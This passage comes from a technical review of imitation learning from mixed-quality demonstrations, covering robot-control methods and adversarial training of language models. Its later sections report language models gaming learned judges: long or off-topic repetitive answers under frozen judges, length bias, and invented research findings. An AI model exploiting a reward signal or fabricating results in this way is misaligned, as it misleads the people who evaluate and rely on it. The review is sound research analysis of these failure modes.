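| Walker2d | 1,623 | 2,170 | 2,244 | 2,278 |
| Swimmer | 52 | 52 | 58 | 54 |

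On HalfCheetah, almost all the improvement came from selecting demonstrations. On Ant, most of it came from replacing GAIL with the Wasserstein version, and AIRL scored 1,815, slightly better than SAIL. VAIL scored only 218 on Ant and 438 on HalfCheetah, so limiting what the discriminator can learn does not by itself solve the problem of bad demonstrators. With better demonstrations, SAIL's lead was smaller. Soft weights raised the return from 3,437 to 4,415 on HalfCheetah and from 2,638 to 3,289 on Ant.

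### When a classifier chooses its own training data

RIL-Co, weighted GAIL and SAIL all use a classifier's or critic's scores to decide how to treat the data that train it, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. BCND, a cloning method that Wang, Du and Xu tested alongside UID, is a simple example. It weights each demonstrated action by the probability that its current policy assigns to that action, then trains again. If 60% of the actions in some state are right, the first policy chooses the right action with probability 0.60, the second with 0.69 and the third with 0.77. After ten rounds of reweighting, the probability is 0.99. If only 40% are right, it falls to 0.01 instead. On Ant, BCND clearly beat plain cloning when half the demonstrations were good but did worse when less than a quarter were.

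Warm-up periods let the classifier train before it starts scoring demonstrations, but that training still uses the contaminated data. Co-training protects against errors that one classifier makes by chance. It offers little protection if every demonstrator takes the same detour, because both halves of the data contain the detour and both classifiers learn to accept it.

These methods can sometimes work even when only a minority of the demonstrations are good, because they also use the agent's early behaviour. RIL-Co and UID both assume that an untrained agent resembles the bad demonstrators, so behaviour unlike the agent's is probably good. The assumption suits demonstrations from early checkpoints, which most of the experiments used. It fails when a demonstrator is skilled but has the wrong goal. For example, a driver who smoothly follows the wrong route looks no more like a beginner than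 one who follows the right route.

A robot can find out through practice that a demonstration is unsuitable because its body cannot perform the movement. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) reduces the influence of such demonstrations without confidence labels or an explicit model of the robot's dynamics. Without a reward, however, the robot cannot find out whether a movement it can perform is worth making.

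The lack of labels also makes these methods hard to tune. Lu and colleagues note that their impossibility result also applies to validation data, so holding back part of a contaminated dataset does not show which classifier is better. RIL-Co's theory gives a value for λ, but the user must choose UID's η, weighted GAIL's β and how fast SAIL lowers its threshold.

A small amount of outside information can resolve the ambiguity in a mixture of good and bad data. Charikar and colleagues show that when good data are a minority, a learner can often still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. Choosing from a list of m answers then takes only about log m verified examples. Similarly, in imitation learning, Pan and colleagues divide demonstrations into two groups without labels, then ask an expert about a single example to find out which group is good.

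## Using extra information to judge or repair demonstrations

People can provide extra information about the demonstrations by scoring some of the recorded pairs, ranking whole trajectories or describing mistakes in words. Sometimes knowing who recorded each demonstration is enough. If the recording is faulty rather than the behaviour, researchers can also use a model to try to restore the damaged values.

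### Confidence scores on some pairs

*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a person has given some of the state-action pairs a confidence score r, the probability that the pair came from the good policy. Wu and colleagues argue that scoring is easier than demonstrating, since a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to produce it.

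Let α again be the share of good data, which the average score estimates. By Bayes' rule, the density of good behaviour at a pair is the density of the whole dataset there multiplied by r/α. GAIL's discriminator can therefore maximise

average of (r/α) · log D over demonstrations + average of log(1 − D) over agent data

If a third of the data is good, a pair with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with a score of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.3. If the scores are correct, the weighted demonstrations have the distribution of the good policy alone, so good data doesn't have to be the majority.

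Scoring every pair would be expensive. 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning) first trains a classifier to predict the missing scores, then runs GAIL with the weights above. In training the classifier, a pair with score r counts as a good example with weight r and as a bad one with weight 1 − r. If g is the classifier's output and ℓ its loss, the cost of the pair is

r · [ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)] + ℓ(−g)

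The last term doesn't contain r, so 2IWIL can estimate it from unscored pairs as well, which makes the estimate less noisy. The method needs a loss from which it can recover probabilities, such as the logistic loss. That rules out the symmetric losses that protect RIL-Co from wrong labels.

Errors in the predicted scores carry over into 2IWIL's imitation step. IC-GAIL, the other method in the paper, avoids predicting scores. It leaves the demonstrations as they are and adds bad behaviour to the agent's side of the comparison, using the scored pairs to represent it:

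average of log D over demonstrations + α · average of log(1 − D) over agent data + average of (1 − r) · log(1 − D) over scored pairs

Both sides now contain the same amount of bad behaviour, so they match only if the agent's own behaviour equals the good policy's. RIL-Co also adds bad pairs to the agent's side, but it has to estimate which pairs are bad.

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on five MuJoCo tasks. One good policy and two half-trained ones each supplied a third of the data. A classifier trained on the demonstration data, rather than human labellers, scored 20% of the pairs. The datasets were small, with 120 scored pairs out of 600 on Ant and only four out of 20 on Hopper.

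Both methods clearly outperformed GAIL trained on all the data. They also beat GAIL trained on the scored pairs alone, whether or not those pairs were weighted, so the unscored pairs helped too. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but ended with better policies, and came close to the good policy on four of the five tasks. The gains were smaller on Walker2d, where weighted GAIL on the scored pairs reached a scaled return of only about 0.2, compared with at least 0.4 elsewhere.

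IC-GAIL's success is a little surprising, because the version in the experiments departs from the theory. When α is small, the agent's data have little influence on the discriminator, so Wu and colleagues raised the agent's share of its side of the comparison from 1/3 to 0.7. The two sides then match when only 48% of the agent's behaviour is good (1/3 divided by 0.7). Perhaps the policy network could not represent that mixture and learned only the good part, but the experiments don't test this.

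Both methods also tolerated normally distributed noise in the scores on Ant. That noise was independent from pair to pair, so the test doesn't cover a labeller who consistently misjudges one kind of behaviour. In the Humanoid comparison described earlier, IC-GAIL earned only about a tenth of GAIL's return from clean demonstrations.

### Rankings of whole trajectories

Comparing two recordings is usually easier than scoring individual pairs. T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) learns a reward from such comparisons. It adds up the learned reward over each trajectory, and models the chance that B ranks above A as

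σ(total reward of B − total reward of A)

Training adjusts the reward network until these chances agree with the rankings. The agent then maximises the learned reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Suppose three drivers stay on the path for two, four and six steps out of ten, and are in the ditch for the rest. An expert ranks the drives by steps on the path, with the most first. If the reward is w for each step on the path and zero in the ditch, the model gives a probability of σ(2w) that the six-step drive ranks above the four-step one. This is above one half for any positive w, so the model agrees with the expert. An agent that maximises this reward stays on the path for all ten steps and beats every demonstrator. GAIL would train the agent to match the average of four steps, because doing better would move it further from the data. Agents trained by distribution matching sometimes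 outscore their experts, as DiffAIL's did, but their training objective doesn't reward this.

The extrapolation can go wrong. If the better drivers happened to keep further right, a reward for being further right would also fit the rankings, and an agent maximising it might drive off the road.

D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation) doesn't need rankings from the expert. It trains a policy by cloning the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of noise to the policy's actions, and ranks trajectories with less noise higher. Pan and colleagues object that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks. For example, a policy that has learned to wait above an object without grasping it might do better with some random actions. The learned reward may also favour a detour that all the demonstrators take, because the least noisy trajectories follow it most closely.

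Pan and colleagues also point out that both methods freeze the reward before training the policy. The agent may then reach states unlike any in the ranked trajectories, and nothing corrects the reward in those states.

In vaguely pairwise imitation learning, annotators skip the difficult comparisons and compare two demonstrations only when their quality differs substantially. This produces a better dataset and a worse one, each still a mixture of good and bad demonstrations. As the previous section noted, two such mixtures are enough to train a classifier if the share of good demonstrations in each is known, and this method estimates those shares.

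### Knowing who recorded each demonstration

Datasets from several people often record who made each demonstration. VILD uses this record to estimate each demonstrator's skill along with the reward. It models a bad action as the right action plus noise, with the amount of noise depending on the demonstrator. ILEED, which learns offline, models bad actions as nearly random. Neither assumption suits a person who makes the same mistake every time.

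LEOS-IL, the method of Pan and colleagues, allows bad behaviour to take any form, but assumes that it is the same for everyone. Demonstrator i's data are

ρᵢ = αᵢ·ρ_good + (1 − αᵢ)·ρ_bad

where αᵢ is the demonstrator's skill, meaning the share of their pairs that come from the good policy.

The scoring network outputs f(s,a), the probability that a pair is good if good and bad pairs are equally common. Nobody has labels for f, but the skill levels connect f to something that is on record. If all demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, the probability that demonstrator i produced a pair is proportional to

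αᵢ·f + (1 − αᵢ)·(1 − f)

LEOS-IL therefore trains the network to predict who produced each pair, with this formula as the last layer, and then removes that layer to get f. The table shows how informative the names are when there are two demonstrators.

| Skill levels | Chance that the more skilled one produced a bad pair | Chance that the more skilled one produced a good pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
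| 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the skill levels are equal, the names give no information about quality. If both levels are low, the names give little information about the bad pairs, which make up most of the data.

The skill levels are unknown too, so LEOS-IL alternates between estimating them and training the network:

1. Give each demonstrator a random skill level between 0.1 and 0.9.
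2. Train the network to predict who produced each pair, holding the skill levels fixed.
3. Set each skill level to the share of that demonstrator's pairs with f above 0.5, and return to step 2.
4. If the final skill levels are nearly identical, with a variance below 0.0005, start again from new random levels.

The check in step 4 helps keep the network's early guesses from reinforcing themselves, but it also rejects some correct answers. For example, if six demonstrators' skills are evenly spaced between 0.08 and 0.12, their variance is about 0.0002, so LEOS-IL would keep restarting unless the user lowered the threshold.

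### A few questions to an expert

Replacing every αᵢ by 1 − αᵢ and f by 1 − f leaves the formula unchanged, so the network can divide the pairs correctly and still label the bad ones as good. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check the predicted labels of five pairs, and they reverse all the labels if most of the five are wrong.

On Ant, asking the expert one question worked nearly as well as asking five. Relying on one question is safe when almost all the labels are correct, but riskier otherwise. On the harder version of Walker2d described below, 86% of the labels were correct before refinement. If the expert checks randomly chosen pairs, asking one question would wrongly reverse the labels about 14% of the time, and asking five would do so about 2% of the time.

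### Refining the scores during practice

The scoring network has so far seen only demonstrations, and may be unreliable on the agent's behaviour. In its online stage, LEOS-IL trains the agent with GAIL's formula, −log(1 − f), and keeps updating the network with three losses:

- The original loss for predicting who produced each demonstrated pair.
- A penalty, −log(1 − f), for giving the agent's own pairs high scores.
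- A "mixup" loss on blends of good and agent data. A blend of 70% of a demonstrated pair thought to be good and 30% of an agent pair has a target score of 0.7, which makes the score change smoothly between the two.

After each update, LEOS-IL selects a user-specified fraction k of the demonstrated pairs, those with the highest scores, as its new set of good data. As the agent improves, its behaviour resembles the good data, but the penalty still counts it as bad, so the network receives conflicting training signals. LEOS-IL therefore freezes the selected set once it has almost stopped changing.

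### LEOS-IL's results

The tests used six demonstrators with 5,000 pairs each, drawn from the same good and bad policies as the earlier results for GAIL on mixed data. Skill levels ran from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other. The table gives average returns over five training runs. Weighted GAIL, described in the previous section, weights demonstrations by the outputs of its discriminator and policy.

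| Task | Good policy | Weighted GAIL, skills 0.1–0.9 | LEOS-IL, skills 0.1–0.9 | Weighted GAIL, skills 0.05–0.15 | LEOS-IL, skills 0.05–0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 972 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 3,976 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 116 | 305 | 49 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 5,639 | 665 | 3,959 | 704 | 2,962 |

LEOS-IL beat every method that trained on the mixed data, including RIL-Co, whose majority assumption did not hold in either test. With the wider range of skills, LEOS-IL also outscored GAIL trained only on the good pairs on every task except HalfCheetah. With low skills, it outscored that version of GAIL only on Ant.

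ILEED's score on Swimmer depends heavily on which checkpoint is used. With the wider range of skills, its best checkpoint earned 345, more than LEOS-IL, but its last five averaged 17, and picking the best one requires the true reward.

In the test with the wider range of skills, the scoring network labelled over 99.9% of the demonstrated pairs correctly before the agent began to practise. With low skills, its precision (the share of pairs labelled good that were good) was only 43% to 79%, but rose to between 88% and 99.9% after the online stage.

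Part of that rise comes from giving LEOS-IL the number of good pairs to select. Pan and colleagues set k to the true share of good data in each test. On Ant with low skills, the network at first labelled about 5,900 pairs as good, including nearly all of the 3,000 that really were good. Limiting the selection to 3,000 removes at least 2,900 pairs, most of them bad if the ranking is reasonably accurate.

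The setting matters a great deal, as the returns on Ant with low skills show:

| Fraction selected, k | 0.05 | 0.10 (true share) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 5,888 | 5,932 | 3,663 | 1,757 |

LEOS-IL's skill estimates could not have replaced this information, because they averaged about 0.20 on this task, and using that as k would have cut the return by 70%. Choosing too small a fraction does much less harm.

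The data also suit the method unusually well. The researchers drew every demonstrator's pairs from the same two policies, so the demonstrators differed only in skill. Real people also differ in style. If two equally good drivers take corners differently, a network that predicts who was driving will learn their styles, and the formula will treat that difference in style as a difference in quality.

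### When LEOS-IL recovers the good policy

A correct score for every pair doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the agent can spend all its time on the few pairs with the highest scores. Pan and colleagues prove that maximising the reward r = −log(1 − f) recovers the good policy under these conditions:

- The scores are exact, and f is below 1 everywhere, so that the reward is finite.
- The learner can represent the good policy.
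- No policy available to the learner ever leaves the region that the demonstrations cover.
- For every available policy π, the sum of r·ρ_π²/ρ_good over the good policy's pairs is no larger than the sum of r·ρ_good.

The last condition rules out policies that gain by concentrating on high-scoring pairs, but it is very strict. If all good pairs earned the same reward, any other policy that visited only those pairs, but with different frequencies, would violate it. In the earlier example of an expert who passes through ten states, an agent that idles in one of them is such a policy.

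The theorem also does not fully match the algorithm. To make the skill levels identifiable, Pan and colleagues assume that some pairs are certainly good (f = 1), but the theorem excludes such pairs. The proof defines f using the dataset's actual share of good pairs, while the algorithm always assumes a share of one half. The two definitions agree in the test with the wider range of skills but not in the test with low skills. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem.

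### Feedback in words

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, label each demonstrated state-action pair with a short text, which, unlike a score, can describe what to do instead. The text gives the current stage of the task, whether the action is good or bad, and how to move. For a robot inserting a peg, the stage might be aligning the peg with the hole, the action might be labelled bad because it misaligns them, and the advice might be to tilt the peg gently upwards.

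The method works offline and has no discriminator. It needs a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger one of mixed quality. A small language model, the captioner, learns to predict the text from the state and action, using all the data. Training then freezes the captioner and clones the expert with an additional loss:

max(0, captioner's loss on the expert's text given the policy's action − the same loss given the expert's action)

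The policy receives a penalty whenever its action makes the expert's description less likely than the expert's own action does. The bad demonstrations influence the policy only through the captioner, which learns from them how descriptions of good and bad actions differ.

The table gives success rates in percent for four of the eight tasks, averaged over five training runs. One column shows the results when a single reward replaces the text, and another shows the results when a category replaces each of the text's three parts.

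| Task | Cloning | With a single reward | With categories | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing two blocks | 34.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 47.2 |
| Closing a box | 54.8 | 63.6 | 82.0 | 80.4 |
| Sweeping a block | 76.0 | 88.4 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Inserting a peg | 66.4 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 67.2 |

Among these four tasks, text labels had their largest lead over category labels on block pushing, where the robot can succeed in several ways. Text's gain over plain cloning was larger on box closing, but categories worked just as well there, so that gain came from the information in the labels rather than from their being written as text. The choice of policy network can matter more than either kind of label. A diffusion policy trained only on the expert data pushed the blocks successfully 83.6% of the time, and adding text labels raised this to 88.0%.

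In the main experiments, a hand-built program rather than a person generated the labels, using features such as the distance to the object and the state of the gripper. Yang and colleagues also tried generating labels with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, giving it images and numerical data from before and after each action. With its labels, cloning closed the box 55.2% of the time, no better than with shuffled labels. Its movement advice matched the program's only 18.8% of the time. Inaccurate advice has little value, though newer models may do better.

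The labels can also be used to select demonstrations. In another test, Yang and colleagues removed the separate expert set and treated any run of consecutive actions labelled good as expert data. On the sweeping task, requiring ten good actions in a row instead of two raised the share of true expert data from 23% to 84%, and plain cloning's success rate from 53.3% to 94.7%. This stricter filtering helped more than adding the language loss to the loosely filtered data, which raised the success rate only to 72.0%.

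### Restoring damaged recordings

The methods above reduce the influence of bad data or learn what is wrong with it. If a sensor has damaged a good demonstration, the original may be recoverable. Chen and colleagues restore such demonstrations with DMDR (diffusion-model-based demonstration restoration), which needs no labels. It assumes that noise affects states and actions independently, and that at least half of the states and at least half of the actions are clean.

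DMDR compresses the states and actions with separate auto-encoders and looks for outliers among the compressed codes. An outlier is a point with far fewer close neighbours than its neighbours have. This local comparison protects rare but essential actions, such as closing the gripper, which a simple threshold on reconstruction error might remove. DMDR marks the half of the states and the half of the actions that look least like outliers as clean, then treats each pair according to its marks:

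- If both the state and the action look clean, the pair trains two diffusion models. One restores a state from its action, and the other restores an action from its state.
- If only one looks noisy, a further network estimates how much noise it contains. DMDR keeps values with little noise and passes the others to the matching diffusion model.
- If both look noisy, DMDR discards the pair, since neither half can guide the restoration of the other.

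The fixed split discards more pairs than necessary. With noise in 20% of the states and 20% of the actions, only about 4% of pairs have noise in both, but DMDR discarded 26% of the pairs in one such test. When the split was made stricter, so that DMDR treated 40% of the values as reliable instead of 50%, success on that task fell from 90.5% to 32.6%, probably because the remaining data covered too little of the task.

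The table gives the results of cloning the noisy and the restored data. The numbers are success rates in percent, except for Walker, where they are returns.

| Task | Share of states and of actions with noise | Noisy data | Restored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object | 20% | 44.4 | 90.5 |
| Pushing an object | 20% | 68.0 | 79.6 |
| Rotating a block in the hand | 40% | 45.6 | 51.7 |
| Walker | 20% | 4,457 | 5,066 |

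The gain on picking was even larger for a diffusion policy, whose success rate rose from 25.8% to 97.4%. Generating the suspect value from scratch worked as well as restoring it on picking, but reached only 3,453 on Walker, so the damaged values on Walker still contained useful information.

The type of noise also matters. Restoration helped with normally distributed noise and with noise with more extreme values. It gave no benefit with zero-mean uniform noise, which spreads points evenly and leaves few obvious outliers. It also handled errors that shifted the damaged values by a constant 0.4, raising success on picking from 8.8% to 76.4%, but 80% of the values in that test were still correct. If a badly calibrated sensor shifts every value, there is no clean majority to learn from.

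Chen and colleagues tested only cloning methods. In principle, restoration could also help a discriminator by removing recorded values that no agent could reproduce. But the restored values come from a model, and a discriminator might learn to recognise that model's errors. DMDR also does not correct poor behaviour that was recorded cleanly.

### What the information costs

The gains in the table come from different tasks and baselines, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

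| Information | What somebody has to supply | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | Scores for a fifth of the pairs (120 on Ant) | Near-expert returns on four of five tasks, from data that were one-third good |
| Rankings | Comparisons of trajectories for T-REX; none for D-REX | A reward that can lead beyond the best demonstration |
| Demonstrators' identities | Names, one to five checked pairs, and the share of good data | Ant return of 6,085, against 1,387 for GAIL |
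| Language labels | A small expert dataset and a labelling program for each task | Success in pushing blocks up from 34% to 47% |
| None, for restoration | Recordings in which at least half the states and half the actions are clean | Success in picking up an object up from 44% to 91% |

Names seem to be the easiest extra information to get, because many datasets already include them. But LEOS-IL also needs to know the share of good data, which an expert could estimate by judging randomly chosen pairs. If the true share is 0.1, a sample of 100 pairs gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.03, and the user could set k somewhat below the estimate to be safe. LEOS-IL would then need about as many judgements on Ant as IC-GAIL did, although each would be a yes or no instead of a probability.

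## Adversarial imitation in training language models

The experiments so far mostly use simulated robots and games. Researchers now use the same scheme to train language models on examples of good answers, for tasks where no program can score an answer reliably. The usual alternative is to ask people which of two answers they prefer, but the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that such labels are costly and often noisy.

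A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The demonstrations are answers from people or from a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to learn from them, is behavioural cloning because it maximises the probability of each recorded token given the text before it.

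### What changes when the actions are words

Choosing a token adds it to the text, so transitions are known and deterministic. Training therefore needs samples from the model only to compare its answers with the demonstrations, not to learn what its actions do.

In the earlier driving example, a vehicle on an undemonstrated side road could return to the main path, where the demonstrations covered every later step. However, a language model that has written a wrong token can never return to a demonstrated state, because every later state contains that token. The discriminator therefore has to judge texts unlike any in the demonstrations, which is feasible because it usually starts as a pretrained language model.

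Models that write out their reasoning before answering regain some of this advantage. If the discriminator receives only the final answer, many lines of reasoning lead to the same result, and the model can find one by trial and error even though the demonstrations contain no reasoning.

The discriminator usually judges a whole answer and gives one reward at the end. Most of the methods below then use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same prompt and gives answer i the advantage

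Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Adding a constant to every reward in the group doesn't change the advantages, so the sign of the reward doesn't encourage long or short episodes the way it did in the locomotion tasks.

TextGAIL (2021) applied GAIL to small pretrained language models. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning, 2024) trained a model to raise the probability of human answers relative to answers from its own previous version, without a separate discriminator. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) interprets this kind of self-play as adversarial imitation.

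### GAD: imitating a stronger model

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model that gives users its text but not its token probabilities. In their method, GAD (generative adversarial distillation), the discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for a score g. It reads the prompt x and one complete answer. Its loss compares the teacher's and the student's answers to the same prompt:

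−log σ(g(x, teacher's answer) − g(x, student's answer))

If the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher than the student's, the loss is 0.13, and if the scores are equal, it is 0.69. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ideal score is the log ratio of the teacher's probability of the answer to the student's, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. GRPO cancels that number, so the ideal reward is equivalent to AIRL's.

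The score g is the student's reward, and GRPO compares eight answers per prompt. Training starts with a warm-up epoch, in which the student is fine-tuned on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. Two adversarial epochs follow. The main baseline is three epochs of fine-tuning.

Ye and colleagues used 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, scored answers to 500 held-out prompts against its own reference answers. The teacher scored 51.7, and its answers averaged 329 tokens.

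| Student | Score before training | Score, fine-tuning | Score, GAD | Length, fine-tuning | Length, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat fine-tuning by 0.5 to 1.6 points. On three other sets of prompts, fine-tuning sometimes made the Qwen students worse, while GAD improved every student. In almost all comparisons, human raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time. A fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than a GAD student did but scored lower, which suggests that fine-tuning copied the teacher's wording more than its quality.

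Replacing the pairwise loss with GAIL's ordinary classification loss lowered the smallest Qwen student's score from 48.9 to 47.9.

### RARO: comparing two answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, let the discriminator see the expert's answer and the policy's side by side. In their method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation), this critic reads the question and both answers, reasons in writing, and then names the expert's answer or declares a tie. It has no classification loss. A single language model plays both critic and policy, and a modified version of GRPO trains it in both roles. On mathematical tasks the rewards are:

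| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identifies the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's | 0 | 1 |

The critic's best strategy is therefore to declare a tie whenever its confidence is below 55%. Ties also make the policy's reward steadier, because an answer as good as the expert's earns 0.6 each time instead of 0 or 1 at random.

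When a problem has only one right answer, the expert's answer works almost like an answer key. A policy that finds the right answer matches the expert, so the critic can do no better than declare a tie. If the critic never declares a tie on a wrong answer, a wrong answer earns a higher average reward than the right one only if the critic mistakes it for the expert's more than 60% of the time.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), DeepMath (general mathematics problems) and poetry writing. Besides fine-tuning, the baselines included:

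- fine-tuning on the expert's answers with explanations that the model had written for them
- preference training that always treats the expert's answer as better than the model's
- reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning for making the expert's answer more probable.

The table gives accuracy in percent, except for poetry, where it gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one.

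| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | Best other baseline | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

RARO came close to the exact checker on Countdown but scored about nine points below it on DeepMath. On Countdown, its accuracy rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens to 61.3% with a limit of 4,096, while fine-tuning stayed at 40.7%. RARO's model had learned to try combinations and discard those that failed, although the demonstrations never showed this process.

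### RAL: judging an answer on its own

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, went back to a classifier that evaluates one answer at a time. In RAL (reinforced adversarial learning), a separate language model, the judge, receives the prompt and the final answer, but not the reasoning, and estimates the probability D that the answer is a reference answer. The reward is D itself, or zero if the answer breaks the required format.

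They tested RAL on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, writing an arithmetic expression in a Python file to reach a target, and turning a text description of a molecule into its chemical formula. Each task has an exact checker, which they used only to measure accuracy. The table gives success rates in percent, with the judge's size in brackets.

| Task | Fine-tuning | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge | Reinforcement learning with the checker |
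|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5 | 86.1 (0.6B) | 94.9 (4B) | 93.8 |
| Arithmetic in code | 44.9 | 71.8 (1.7B) | 87.8 (32B) | 85.8 |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5 | 77.3 (8B) | 81.6 (32B) | 67.9 |

On the first two tasks, RAL's lead over the checker is within the margin of error, and RAL trained for longer. The results therefore show that a learned reward can match an exact one, but not that it is better. On chemical formulas, fine-tuning beat every other method.

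RAL may have learned formulas faster than the checker-trained model because its judge tended to give higher scores to wrong answers that were closer to the right one. A checker gives every wrong answer zero, so GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all the answers are wrong.

Larger judges helped RAL but not GAD, where a 7B discriminator lowered a 3B student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. One possible reason, which nobody has tested directly, is that small judges lack the ability to recognise a wrong product, while a larger judge of chat answers mainly becomes quicker at spotting the student's style.

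### Length and style instead of correctness

The block-lifting discriminators identified the expert by irrelevant features, and discriminators of text can do the same. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) measured this effect with R-AIRL, a method that trains a critic on written reasoning and uses AIRL's reward formula. When the critic only separated expert reasoning from the policy's, its reward correlated only 0.18 with correctness, and a 3B model solved 31% of a set of school mathematics problems.

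Fanconi and colleagues then changed the labels so that the policy's reasoning counted as a good example if it reached the same final answer as the expert's. The correlation rose to 0.47 and the success rate to 56%. Adding expert reasoning with deliberate errors as bad examples raised the correlation to 0.54 and reduced the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11, but hardly changed the success rate. The main gain came from comparing final answers with the expert's, which is nearly the same as using an exact checker when the expert is right.

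R-AIRL can also reward reasoning at every token, but this makes the rewards less stable. On the same problems, a 7B model reached 85.8% with one reward per answer, 38.4% with a reward at every token, and 70.1% with fine-tuning.

GAD's results suggest a bias towards longer answers. On the held-out chatbot prompts, its students' answers were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, while fine-tuned students stayed within 4% of the teacher's length. All five GAD students wrote longer answers on these prompts than before training, although Ye and colleagues write that GAD preserves the student's original length. The researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable lengths, so the published lengths may understate this bias. If GPT-4o favours longer answers, as language-model judges often do, length explains part of GAD's lead.

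Bou and colleagues' hardest task shows that a good imitation can be far from a correct answer. A 32B model learned to write abstracts for US medical research grants from only the title. Researchers who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD were shown a real and a generated abstract. They mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before the model was trained. The trained model's abstracts included hypotheses based on preliminary findings, which it must have invented because it had none to draw on. The judge could not penalise this. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge.

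When a checker is available, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies the discriminator's reward by the checker's output, so a wrong answer gets zero reward even if its style is right.

### Why the judge has to keep learning

Frozen rewards are as easy to exploit in text as in robotics. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator against a fine-tuned student, then froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. GAD, which kept retraining the discriminator, remained stable for the whole run.

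Bou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, as a frozen judge of research abstracts. The reward it gave rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, even though Haiku's instructions stated that the real abstracts were medical. With RAL's own judge, the abstracts stayed varied and on medical subjects. But Haiku had never trained on the real abstracts, so freezing may not be the only cause of the difference.

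A judge that trains only on the latest answers stops detecting earlier tricks, and the policy can return to them. RARO avoids this by taking half of the critic's comparisons from a store of past answers. Without the store, the 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues also added a store of past answers to GAD-style training and gained 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points without training the discriminator on more data.

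Flat rewards also recur in a new form, with the student's answers to a prompt all scoring nearly the same. GRPO compares these answers with one another, but GAD's discriminator learns to compare them with the teacher's. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that, for a given average student score, GAD's loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2, the average loss is 0.18 when two student answers score −1 and 1, and 0.13 when both score 0. In a GAD run, about 8.5% of groups had a score spread below 15% of the overall spread. GRPO divides by the group's spread, so it magnifies any noise in the scores of these groups.

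The proof assumes a fixed average, but real training does not keep the average fixed. An ideal discriminator would still give a higher score to an answer that is more typical of the teacher. Cui and colleagues' remedy pushes each group's scores towards a standard spread, which may also create score differences between equally good answers.

### Wrong and mixed-quality demonstrations

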